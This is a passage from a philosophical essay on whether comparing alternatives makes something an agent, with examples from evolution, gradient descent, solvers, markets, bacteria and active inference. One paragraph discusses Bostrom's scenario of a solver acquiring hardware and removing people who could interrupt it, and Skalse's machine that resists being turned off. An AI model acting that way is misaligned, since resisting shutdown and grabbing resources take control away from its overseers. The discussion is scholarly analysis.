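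A less obvious example concerns risk, and Birch takes it from the economist Arthur Robson in a review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. One type of organism chooses a lottery that gives it 1 or 9 offspring with equal probability, and another type chooses a lottery that gives it 1 or 8. Any individual who wants offspring should prefer the first. Suppose, however, that a single coin toss, such as whether the summer is dry, decides the result for everyone in the first lottery, whereas each organism in the second gets its own toss. The second type then averages about 4.5 offspring per organism in every generation. Over one good year and one bad year, the first type multiplies by 9 × 1 = 9 and the second by 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25. The second type takes over, even though each of its members chose the lottery with fewer expected offspring.

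If Mother Nature wants long-run growth, she chose correctly in the lotteries but not in the case of the cheats, which reduced growth. If we have to attribute a new goal to her for each example, she is no more of an agent than the lectern, to which we could attribute the goal of staying where it is.

Okasha is more sympathetic to treating an organism as an agent, provided that it has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its own fitness. Birch replies that the parts of a watch also serve one purpose, and nobody thinks a watch is an agent. He suggests that organisms are different because they behave flexibly. An animal can respond to a situation in several ways, so it faces something like a choice. A gene has no such options, and Birch regards talk of a gene "choosing" between its possible forms as a useful fiction about a population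 in which one form replaces another.

The same reasoning applies to selection. The variants in a population are different organisms, not things that selection could do, so selection compares alternatives only in the sense that some do better than others.

### Dennett's four kinds of creature

Comparison by trial and error can also happen within one animal's life. Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, ranks creatures by how they come to behave well. *Darwinian* creatures have fixed designs, and those with bad designs die out. *Skinnerian* creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards. *Popperian* creatures test actions in their heads and discard the stupid ones before trying any. This, in Karl Popper's phrase, "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". *Gregorian* creatures, named after the psychologist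 Richard Gregory, also think with tools that others have made, above all words.

Suppose a poisonous berry spreads into a forest. Among Darwinian creatures, those that like the berry die, and after many generations most of the survivors dislike it. A Skinnerian creature eats one, falls ill and, if it recovers, never eats another. A Popperian creature sees a bird collapse after eating one, works out what would happen if it did the same, and leaves the berries alone. A Gregorian creature can learn that the berries are poisonous by reading a warning sign.

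To choose well without trying each action first, a Popperian creature needs an inner environment that favours roughly the actions the real world would reward. Dennett says this inner environment has to hold a lot of information about the outer one, but it can't simply be a replica, because a real hot stove inside your head would burn you.

Weighing alternatives, as the deliberative account describes it, begins with Popperian creatures, which look ahead before they act. But a Skinnerian creature already seems to act. If it presses a lever because pressing has been rewarded, the press is something it does. Looking ahead is a large advantage because it makes a creature safer and quicker to adapt, but it doesn't seem to be what makes the creature an agent.

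Skinner thought that learning from rewards was continuous with natural selection, and the similar formulas for the simple learner and the spreading variant support his view. Yet we readily call a rat that learns this way an agent, but not a population of beetles that is slowly turning green. They compare alternatives too similarly for that to explain the difference. A more promising explanation is that the rat moves its own paw and gets the food, while the population as a whole neither moves nor eats.

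It is hard to say which creatures count as Popperian. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) notes that Dennett sometimes includes any creature whose new behaviour isn't completely blind, and says that even classical conditioning meets this standard. In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food. This can change what the animal does without any test of what its actions would bring about. Godfrey-Smith thinks a Popperian creature must have something inside it that assesses consequences. He thinks it isn't clear whether any animals besides humans qualify, though some mammals and birds might.

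He illustrates the difference with fruit that falls when the wind shakes a branch. An animal capable only of classical conditioning can learn to expect fruit when it feels wind. A Skinnerian animal that happens to shake the branch gets fruit and shakes it again. A third animal might see the wind at work and realise that it could shake the branch itself. When researchers gave New Caledonian crows and two-year-old children a puzzle of this form, the children realised that they could produce the effect themselves. The crows did not, and behaved like Skinnerian animals, repeating whatever had got them food.

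This also bears on Frankfurt's spider. A 2013 survey of learning in invertebrates by Clint Perry, Andrew Barron and Ken Cheng, on which Godfrey-Smith relies, lists classical conditioning in spiders but no learning from the results of their own actions. The survey can't show that spiders lack this ability, because researchers may have used the wrong test or never published a failure. But if spiders do lack it, they don't even compare actions by trying them out, so a defender of the deliberative account can't easily count them as agents by lowering the standard to that kind of comparison.

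Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, calls the four kinds deliberate caricatures and describes creatures that fall between them. A rat that gets sick after eating something avoids its taste from then on, sometimes after a single experience. The taste has acquired a warning "smell", so the rat rejects the food without working out what would happen if it ate it. Dennett thinks some early Popperian creatures ranked their options by immediate feelings of this sort, and that people do so too when they dismiss an idea because they don't like the sound of it. If he is right, there may be no definite point at which animals began to weigh alternatives.

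### Gradient descent

Engineers train most neural networks by gradient descent. It needs a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network is doing, and it repeatedly changes the weights in whatever direction reduces the loss fastest. Suppose there is only one weight, *w*, and the loss is (*w* − 5)². At *w* = 2 the loss is 9. The slope of the loss is 2(*w* − 5), which at this point is −6. To take a step, the procedure multiplies the slope by a small number, here 0.1, and subtracts the result:

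2 − 0.1 × (−6) = 2.6.

The loss is now 5.76. The next step moves *w* to 3.08, and each step after that removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 5.

The slope at *w* = 2 shows that raising *w* by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.06. Gradient descent never makes that particular change, so it uses information about an alternative that doesn't exist. Natural selection can't do this. It would need some copies with *w* at 1.9 and others at 2.1, with losses of 9.61 and 8.41, and the better copies would then have to multiply. In a network with a billion weights, gradient descent gets all billion slopes with about as much computation as running the network a few times.

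However, it looks ahead only a very short way. If the multiplier is 1.1 instead of 0.1, the step takes *w* from 2 to 8.6, and the loss rises to 12.96. If the slope stayed constant, a step of 6.6 would lower the loss by 39.6, which is impossible because the loss was only 9 and can't be negative. The basic procedure takes the step anyway because it doesn't calculate the loss at the new value of *w* before moving.

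Gradient descent doesn't compare one outcome with another. Describing its step as the best of all the small changes of that size doesn't show that it does, since we could also describe the thrown stone as taking the best path. A marble sinking through thick honey to the bottom of a bowl follows almost the same rule as *w*, moving faster where the slope is steeper. But the marble is simply pushed, while the computer stores the number −6, which represents something about a change that hasn't been made.

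A common refinement does. Before moving, the program works out the loss for several multipliers and uses the best.

| Multiplier | New *w* | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 5.76 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 9 |

This program represents three steps it could take, predicts the result of each, and takes the second because of its predicted result. Taken literally, the deliberative account makes it an agent. Yet few people would say so, and the few lines of code that were added to it don't seem to be the sort of thing that could create one. (Kenton and colleagues do count the training process as an agent in some cases, but because it adapts, and the version without the refinement adapts as well.)

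### Solvers and route planners

Many useful programs compare alternatives far more thoroughly than this and still seem not to act. A logic solver looks for a way to make a set of statements all true. Suppose you want Ann or Bob to come to dinner. Bob will come only if Ann does, Ann will come only if Cal does, and Bob and Cal mustn't meet. The solver might first try including Bob. Then Ann must come, so Cal must come, and Bob and Cal meet. It then tries leaving Bob out and finds that inviting Ann and Cal works. It has worked out the consequences of something that never happens, but it doesn't invite anybody.

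Skalse (2019), in *Two Senses of "Optimizer"*, points out that people use the word both for a system that solves an optimisation problem and for a system that pushes its surroundings in some direction. A solver is an optimiser only in the first sense. If you connected its output to a robot's controls, you would have no reason to expect the robot to achieve anything in particular. A simple trial-and-error learner fits only the second sense, because it steadily gets more reward from its surroundings without running an internal search.

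One objection is that a computer is part of the world, so a solver does push the computer it runs on in some direction. Skalse answers by comparing two machines. One solves mathematical problems very fast. The other also solves them, but tries to stop people from turning it off. Only the second is trying to control what happens to the computer, and the first may be the better solver. This reply is convincing because every program changes the memory it runs in, without necessarily aiming at those changes.

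The distinction matters to Nick Bostrom's warning in *Superintelligence* that software searching hard enough for a solution might find a plan that starts with acquiring more computers and getting rid of people who could interrupt it. Skalse objects that becoming a stronger solver doesn't by itself turn a program into something that acts on its surroundings. A participant in the discussion replied that a solver might search for the program that would give it the answer soonest, and that this program might work by obtaining hardware from outside. Skalse answered that this depends on how the system is built. That seems right, but it means someone who calls a program "only a solver" needs to know what its search covers.

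Another participant prefers to define an agent as an optimiser that searches over what *its own action* should be. This would explain why a route planner isn't an agent. Suppose the bridge takes 20 minutes and the tunnel 25, and the planner recommends the bridge. If a thousand drivers ask at once, it sends them all to the bridge, where the journey now takes 40 minutes. The planner compared what would happen if you took the bridge with what would happen if you took the tunnel, but driving is your action. The planner's own action, if it has one, is to display a route, and it never compared the effects of displaying one route with those of displaying the other. A planner that did compare these would send some drivers through the tunnel.

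### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) draws a related distinction. A *selection* process can try out any of the possibilities, get feedback on each and try again, and usually only the final choice matters. An example is searching for a target with a device that could teleport you to any point in space and back until you found it. In *control*, a system gets only one attempt, as when a heat-seeking missile follows a single path through the air and every turn affects which turns are available later.

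People can disagree more about how good a controller is than about how good a search program is. A search program evaluates several candidates, so we can compare the one it picks with the rest. A guided missile takes only one path, so to judge how well it did we have to decide which other paths it could have taken.

Like the missile, a person gets only one try. The commuter can't take the bus, see what happens, and then repeat the same morning on foot, but she can imagine both mornings before choosing one. Demski makes the same point about chess programs, which play each game once but examine many moves internally. A creature that deliberates selects among options inside a model in order to control what happens outside it.

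Demski admits that the distinction isn't precise. He considers defining selection as optimisation in which only the end result counts, but notes that natural selection doesn't fit this definition because every generation has to survive. The distinction is still useful for sorting optimisers.

| | Controls its surroundings | Doesn't control them |
|---|---|---|
| Compares imagined options | Commuter, predictive controller | Route planner, logic solver |
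| Doesn't compare them | Thermostat, plant | Bottle cap, thrown stone |

If comparing alternatives were the mark of agency, the solver would be an agent and the plant wouldn't. Most people would probably be more inclined to call the plant an agent, since it at least turns towards the light. Demski, who describes plants as very complex thermostats, thinks things become agent-like at some point before they start to search. Hubinger and colleagues say plants aren't trying to achieve anything and merely carry out rules that evolution selected in advance. But they were looking for systems with objectives of their own, which may not be the same as looking for systems that act.

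### Markets and firms

People also attribute choices to markets. Suppose that at £2 a loaf, people in a town want 120 loaves a day and the bakers bake 90. The shelves are empty by noon, so the bakers raise their prices. At £3, people want only 80 loaves and the bakers bake 110, so prices fall. They settle at £2.50, where people want 100 loaves and the bakers bake 100. Each baker and customer may compare their own options, but nobody has to compare outcomes for the town. The price responds to shortages and surpluses roughly as a thermostat responds to a cold or hot room.

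A market also selects among firms. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes this as optimisation on two levels. Firms look ahead by planning, which is fast but may be mistaken. Bankruptcy is slow and wasteful, but it tests firms against reality and removes those that planned badly.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group such as a firm can be an agent in its own right. One of their reasons is that a group can't always form sensible views just by adding up its members' views. Suppose three directors agree to open a shop if and only if there is demand for it and the firm can afford it.

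| | Demand? | Affordable? | Open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on all three questions, it contradicts itself. To avoid this, it might vote only on demand and cost and accept whatever those votes imply. It will then open the shop even though two of the three directors think it shouldn't, so the decision is in a sense the board's and not that of most directors.

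A firm like this can estimate the cost of several plans, choose one for its expected results, and tell its staff to carry it out. It therefore meets the deliberative account fairly straightforwardly. The bread market doesn't, because it has no procedure for forming a view about what it should do. Whether the firm acts *in addition to* its directors and staff is harder to say, but the claim that it does at least has a definite subject.

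Okasha reaches a similar view of animal groups. He accepts a group as agent-like only in the rare cases where something has suppressed competition within it, so that its members serve one purpose. Advanced insect societies may qualify. Birch mentions a Brazilian ant, *Forelius pusillus*, whose workers close up the nest every evening. Some do it from the outside and are dead by morning. This is easier to understand as the colony protecting itself than as those workers acting for themselves. But a colony, unlike a board, may protect itself without any part of it representing the alternatives.

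### A link to action and a stake in the outcome

The route planner and the solver show that comparing alternatives isn't enough for agency. The most obvious thing they lack is a link to action. An agent's options must be things it could do itself, it must choose among them based on what doing each would bring about, and the choice must lead it to do one of them. If you put the route planner in charge of a car, you get something like the robot taxi described earlier, and it becomes much more natural to say that it turned left.

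The link needn't lead to the outside world. A mathematician who lies still and works through a proof is doing something, even if nothing in the room changes. She can choose a different approach because she expects it to be more fruitful, whereas a basic solver goes through the possibilities in a fixed order. Demski points out that some search programs model the problem to decide what to examine next. In those programs, choosing the next calculation begins to look like a small action.

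The predictive controller already has the link, because the heater runs at the setting it picks. If we still hesitate to call it an agent, that may be because it has no stake in the outcome. A freezing room is bad for the people in it, not for the controller. Similarly, a lower loss doesn't benefit gradient descent, and nothing is better or worse for natural selection.

It is less clear that an agent must have a stake. People sometimes do things that make no difference to them, such as kicking a stone along the pavement, but things can still go well or badly for them in general. A harder case is a robot that behaves exactly as the commuter does, planning its mornings and apologising when it is late, but for which nothing is good or bad. It would be strange to insist that this robot had never crossed a road. So the link to action seems necessary for agency, but a stake may not be, even if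 the lack of one may explain why we hesitate to call simple devices agents.

Adding either requirement also creates a difficulty for the deliberative account. A spider moves its own legs and goes hungry if its web fails, so it meets both requirements whether or not it compares alternatives. Anyone who adds them to the account has to explain what comparison still contributes.

It isn't obvious what would give a device a stake. Suppose the predictive controller runs on a battery that fails permanently below 5 °C. The controller will then keep working only if it keeps the room warm enough. But an engineer could easily have added the battery, and we may still doubt that the cold is bad *for* the controller.

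## Self-maintenance, boundaries and the observer's frame

Some philosophers and biologists think that devices such as the predictive controller aren't agents because they have no goals of their own. On their view, a bacterium is an agent, whether or not it compares options, because it has to keep itself going. Other researchers argue that something is an agent only relative to some way of describing it. If either view is right, weighing alternatives is a poor mark of agency.

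### Three conditions

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde derive three conditions for agency from the idea that an agent does something by itself, according to a goal or norm, in an environment.

An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every agent's boundary depended on an observer in this way, the observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because its chemical reactions build the membrane that holds them together.

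An agent must also be the source of its activity. As the soaring bird showed, this can't mean that it supplies the energy. Statistics about which changes come first don't help much either. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way, except for a split second at the start. Barandiaran and colleagues propose instead that an agent *modulates* its interaction with its surroundings. If *S* is the state of the system and *E* the state of its surroundings, then

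d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*) and d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*),

where *Q* is the set of conditions that govern the interaction. These equations treat the two sides alike. But for some period *T*, the agent also changes one of the conditions, *p*:

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>T</sub>(*S*).

The diver's leg muscles end her contact with the ground, and from then on gravity moves her as it would move anyone. If the edge of the cliff had crumbled, she would also have lost contact with the ground, but her muscles wouldn't have caused it.

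Finally, an agent must regulate its interaction by a norm, which it can fail to meet, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravitation. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they follow no norm of hers, so they aren't actions. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets the kitten's need, but the mother does the regulating. For a simple living thing, the norm comes from whatever it needs to stay alive. Barandiaran (2025) writes in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* that in agents, norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria, which would separate a bacterium from a marble in a bowl.

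The formal definition combines the three conditions and doesn't mention options or forecasts. An agent is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would tend to run down by itself. The network needs certain things from its surroundings, and it adjusts how it interacts with them in ways that help keep some of its processes going.

### A bacterium, a thermostat and a chess program

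The bacterium *E. coli* swims in straight runs, separated by tumbles that point it in a random new direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising. Suppose it could move only left or right, and that runs towards the food lasted two seconds on average and runs away from it one second. On average, it would spend two of every three seconds swimming towards the food and one swimming away, so it would approach the food at a third of its swimming speed.

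This bacterium meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds and repairs it, it controls its own swimming, and the food keeps the metabolism going. But the only comparison it makes is between the food concentration now and a moment ago. As Barandiaran and colleagues point out, it has no access to its own movements through space, so it can't represent the food as being on the left, let alone compare going left with going right.

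A thermostat modulates an interaction, because switching the heater on changes how the room's temperature behaves. But none of its parts rebuilds any other, and they would last just as long if they were separated. Its norm comes from the person who set the dial. A chess program compares options far more thoroughly than any bacterium, but it doesn't produce itself either, and it runs equally well whether it wins or loses.

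| | Maintains its own boundary | Modulates its interaction | Has a norm from its own upkeep | Compares options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thermostat | No | Yes | No | No |
| Chess program | No | Yes | No | Yes |

So the two accounts disagree about both the bacterium and the chess program. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda describes the difference as one between the intrinsic goals of organisms and the derivative goals that designers give to thermostats and guided missiles.

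Where a goal came from can't settle whether it is the agent's own, though. The commuter may need to be on campus by nine only because her employer says so, but getting there is still her goal. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that a person can adopt a norm from her society, provided that she is the one who succeeds or fails by it and that this has some effect on her.

The predictive controller whose battery fails in the cold is a harder case. In a cold house, the controller needs the battery, the battery needs warmth, the warmth needs the heater, and the heater needs the controller. Each process depends on another and enables another, and each stops without the rest. When someone opens a window, the controller turns up the heating, which keeps the loop going. On a literal reading of the definition, this loop seems to be an agent.

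Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that regulation must come from the system as a whole, not from a part that follows a fixed norm, and the controller's target of 20 °C is fixed. But this reply may exclude some of what bacteria do. Bacteria also swim towards certain chemicals they can't digest, because their receptors respond to the chemical and not to its benefits. The overtrained rat similarly presses a lever for food it would refuse. Barandiaran and colleagues count a bacterium as an agent when its swimming depends on its metabolism, but leave open what to say about reflexes and other useful mechanisms that work independently of the rest of the organism.

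Agents also do things that shorten their lives. Males of the marsupial genus *Antechinus* mate so intensely that they die soon after the breeding season, and a person can go on hunger strike. The definition can accommodate the hunger striker, because the self-maintaining network needn't be a metabolism and could consist of habits or a way of life. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, likewise notes that the three conditions don't mention being alive, and uses them to argue that groups and combinations of people and machines can be agents. But the account excludes less as we allow more kinds of self-maintenance, and it is still hard to say what mating maintains in the male *Antechinus*.

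### Whether organisms really are agents

Biologists disagree about whether all organisms are agents or only behave as if they were. In 2022 Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh argued that agency could fill gaps left by gene-focused explanations. They defined agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own upkeep by regulating itself in response to the conditions it meets.

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, reply that current biology doesn't support the idea. They recognise two kinds of goal-directedness. One is adaptation, which natural selection explains, and the other requires mental representations of goals, which perhaps very few animals have. They see no third kind that yeast, ferns and mammals might all share. When glucose runs low and lactose is available, *E. coli* switches on genes for digesting lactose. DiFrisco and Gawne prefer to describe the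 cell as a system with two stable states rather than say it makes a choice, because a heated fluid can also switch between patterns of flow. They also deny that it helps to credit bacteria with a small amount of human agency, just as it wouldn't help to say that the wingless ancestors of birds flew to a lesser degree.

Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, accuses them of a category error, because agency is something to explain, not a rival explanation. Natural selection gave animals eyes, but explaining how vision works requires optics and neuroscience. Similarly, selection may explain why hares flee from foxes, but not why a particular hare turned left when it did.

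The two sides disagree less than they appear to. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), Sultan denies that her view involves anything "supra-materialistic", and DiFrisco accepts talk of an organism's decisions as shorthand for a mechanism. Samir Okasha adds that "agency" often seems to be just a fancy synonym for the ability to respond differently in different conditions. The two sides still disagree about whether biologists need a category that includes the hare and the bacterium but not the heated fluid.

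Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, offer a test for such a category: a thing is a candidate for having goals if it could still maintain itself and reproduce after being moved to a random place in its normal environment. A free-living cell and a whole beehive pass. A gene or a heart fails because it works only in a particular position within something larger. It can still be useful to say that the heart is *for* pumping blood, but the goal belongs to the animal.

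Nobody in this debate has shown that bacteria weigh alternatives, and Sultan and Ball don't think agency requires it. DiFrisco comes closest to the deliberative account, arguing that the word "agency" gets its meaning from the way people talk about one another's beliefs, intentions and deliberation. The word may come from there, but it doesn't follow that a spider walking across a floor isn't acting.

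### Agency relative to a frame

Bourrat and Barron admit that their test depends on which environment the tester chooses. For example, a chromosome fails the test in the cell as a whole but can pass it within the nucleus. Abel and colleagues argue that every judgment about agency depends on such choices, which they call a reference frame. They split the 2009 account into four conditions, treating adaptation as separate from having a goal, and argue that each depends on a frame.

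The first condition is a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. The stick can count as part of her or as part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing. Similarly, we could count a learning program's random number generator as inside or outside the program.

The next condition is that an agent be the source of its actions. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it isn't the source of its fall. But we need a causal model to trace an action to its source, and the answer depends on which variables we include. For instance, leaving out the designer's blueprint made a thermometer look like a decision.

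As for goals, every system fits some goal, as the lectern did. Even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 °C could have the goal of staying there. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour at all, since it makes all actions equally good. To exclude such goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals. (Orseau and colleagues' probability that a system is an agent depended on the observer in a similar way.)

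Finally, whether a system adapts depends on which changes in behaviour we count, as we saw with the language model whose weights are frozen. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh remarked in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so what matters is what it adapts to.

Abel and colleagues illustrate their claim by considering a thermostat with a target of 20 °C under two frames.

| | Frame A | Frame B |
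|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Sensor, dial and switch | Switch only |
| Source of the action | The device turns on the heater | The sensor moves the switch |
| Goal | 20 °C at the sensor | None |
| What counts as adapting | Turning the heating on or off | Changing the rule for doing so |
| Agent? | Yes | No |

This needn't make agency arbitrary. If you walk forwards at 1 m/s on a train moving at 30 m/s, your velocity is 1 m/s relative to the train and 31 m/s relative to the ground. Neither figure is arbitrary, because anyone who knows the train's velocity can convert one into the other. Much is also the same in both frames. If a passenger behind you walks forwards at 2 m/s relative to the train, they gain on you at 1 m/s and bump into you at the same moment in both frames.

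Agency has no conversion rule of this kind, and Abel and colleagues leave a precise definition of frames to later work. Their four choices have different effects. Changing the boundary changes which thing is being described, since the switch and the whole device are different things, as a person and her hand are. Changing what counts as adapting is more like changing what the word "adaptive" means. Neither change affects what the thermostat does. In both frames, it turns the heating off at 20.5 °C and keeps the heater on if the heater starts to cool the room.

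The argument about goals is weaker, because it confuses a system's goal with what an observer can learn about that goal by watching. Abel and colleagues themselves say that behaviour leaves the reward undetermined "without intervention", and an experimenter can intervene, for instance by taking the mouse's cheese out of its yellow dish. There might be some pairs of goals that no experiment could distinguish, but showing this would take a further argument.

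Much of the relativity is therefore harmless if people state their frame. The simple learner in the mouse's place adapts over a hundred trials but not within one, and both statements are true whoever makes them. But the comparison with velocity fails in one respect, because nobody has shown even that a person is more of an agent than a stone in every reasonable frame. Without some limit on which frames are reasonable, an observer could pick one in which the two are agents to the same degree.

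Barandiaran and colleagues might object that frames bring back the regress of observers. But a frame is only a set of variables and standards, and no one has to adopt it, just as the train would move relative to the ground if there were no physicists. Their own account also involves frames, since they concede that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition *p* that the agent modulates or as an ordinary variable.

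### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference describes simple regulators and planners in the same terms. In *Am I Self-Conscious?*, Friston (2018) begins with the fact that living things keep returning to the same limited set of states. This implies that some quantity falls as they return. He identifies this quantity with *surprise*, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of a state according to a model of the system. He therefore argues that we can describe all biological processes as a kind of inference.

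We can describe a thermostat in the same way. Suppose we model the room's temperature *T* as a bell curve centred on 20 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. Apart from a constant, the surprise is then 2(*T* − 20)², which is 8 at 18 °C and 2 at 19 °C, so heating a cold room reduces surprise. But we supplied the bell curve, and the thermostat doesn't contain one. The energy of a marble settling in a bowl also falls as the marble returns to the bottom, so this kind of description alone can't separate agents from other things.

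On this theory, they differ in the kind of model they have. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015), in *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, explain reflex-like, habitual and goal-directed behaviour with one scheme, and suggest how evolution might have led from simple controllers to more complex, layered ones. A planner's model covers what would happen under each of several courses of action, and the planner favours the one it expects to lead to the least surprise. Since the model includes what the creature needs, a surprising outcome is usually bad.

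*Conscious active inference I* (2025) uses "temporal depth" for how far into the future a system can look and "counterfactual depth" for how many possible trajectories it can consider. The two can vary independently. *E. coli* suppresses its genes for respiration when it gets warmer, in anticipation of running out of oxygen, but it prepares for only that one future. The plain thermostat considers no futures, while the predictive controller considers three, each an hour long. If the controller could choose among its three settings every hour for six hours, it would have 3⁶ = 729 plans to consider.

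Depth of this kind is also different from having many layers of perception. *'Seeing the Dark'* (2018) explains that the upper layers may track things that change slowly without the system planning further ahead. For example, a creature could track the seasons and never consider more than its next step.

Both papers connect this depth with consciousness, which is a separate question from agency. Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020) use a similar idea to separate cognition from the simpler flexibility of bacteria. For them, cognition requires that a creature be able to detach itself from the present and consider what would happen if it acted differently. For the deliberative account, this would make weighing alternatives a matter of degree, with a natural starting point, since comparing requires at least two courses of action.

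### Measuring counterfactual depth

To measure this depth, an experimenter must first fix a frame by deciding how long a step is and what counts as a separate option. She can then change a consequence several steps away and see whether the system's first action changes. Suppose she tells a controller that energy will cost three times as much in five hours. If it heats the house more now to use less then, its plans reach at least five hours ahead. To measure how many options a system considers, she can improve the rejected ones, one at a time. If the commuter would switch to any of seven other routes on hearing that it had become faster, her choice depends on at least eight routes.

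The system mustn't have practised with the change, or the Q-learning program that came to prefer a door with a delayed reward would seem to look ahead. A fixed rule such as "heat the house before prices rise" could also pass the test without any forecast of the house's temperature. So the experimenter also has to look inside the system and check whether altering a forecast alters the choice, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban network's plans. The answer may not be a single number, as with the chess network Leela.

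In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) object that the mathematics of active inference lets an observer credit a simple feedback system with a model that only the observer has. They mention Braitenberg vehicles, which are small imaginary machines with sensors wired directly to their wheels. In one version, each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, so a lamp on the left makes the right wheel turn faster and the vehicle swings towards the lamp. An observer can describe the vehicle as inferring where the lamp is and steering towards it, but it has only two wires connecting its sensors to its wheels.

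Some theorists reply by stating exactly when an observer may interpret a system's states as beliefs, and by their standard even the vehicle has a model. Horibe and Suzuki think this doesn't explain how such a system comes to regulate itself, and they look for variables that the system forms and uses for itself. Their objection is a good reason not to infer counterfactual depth from the equations, but it is much weaker against depth that an experimenter has measured by intervening. She could change the controller's forecast for five o'clock and watch the heating change at noon, whereas the vehicle's two wires contain no forecast for her to change.
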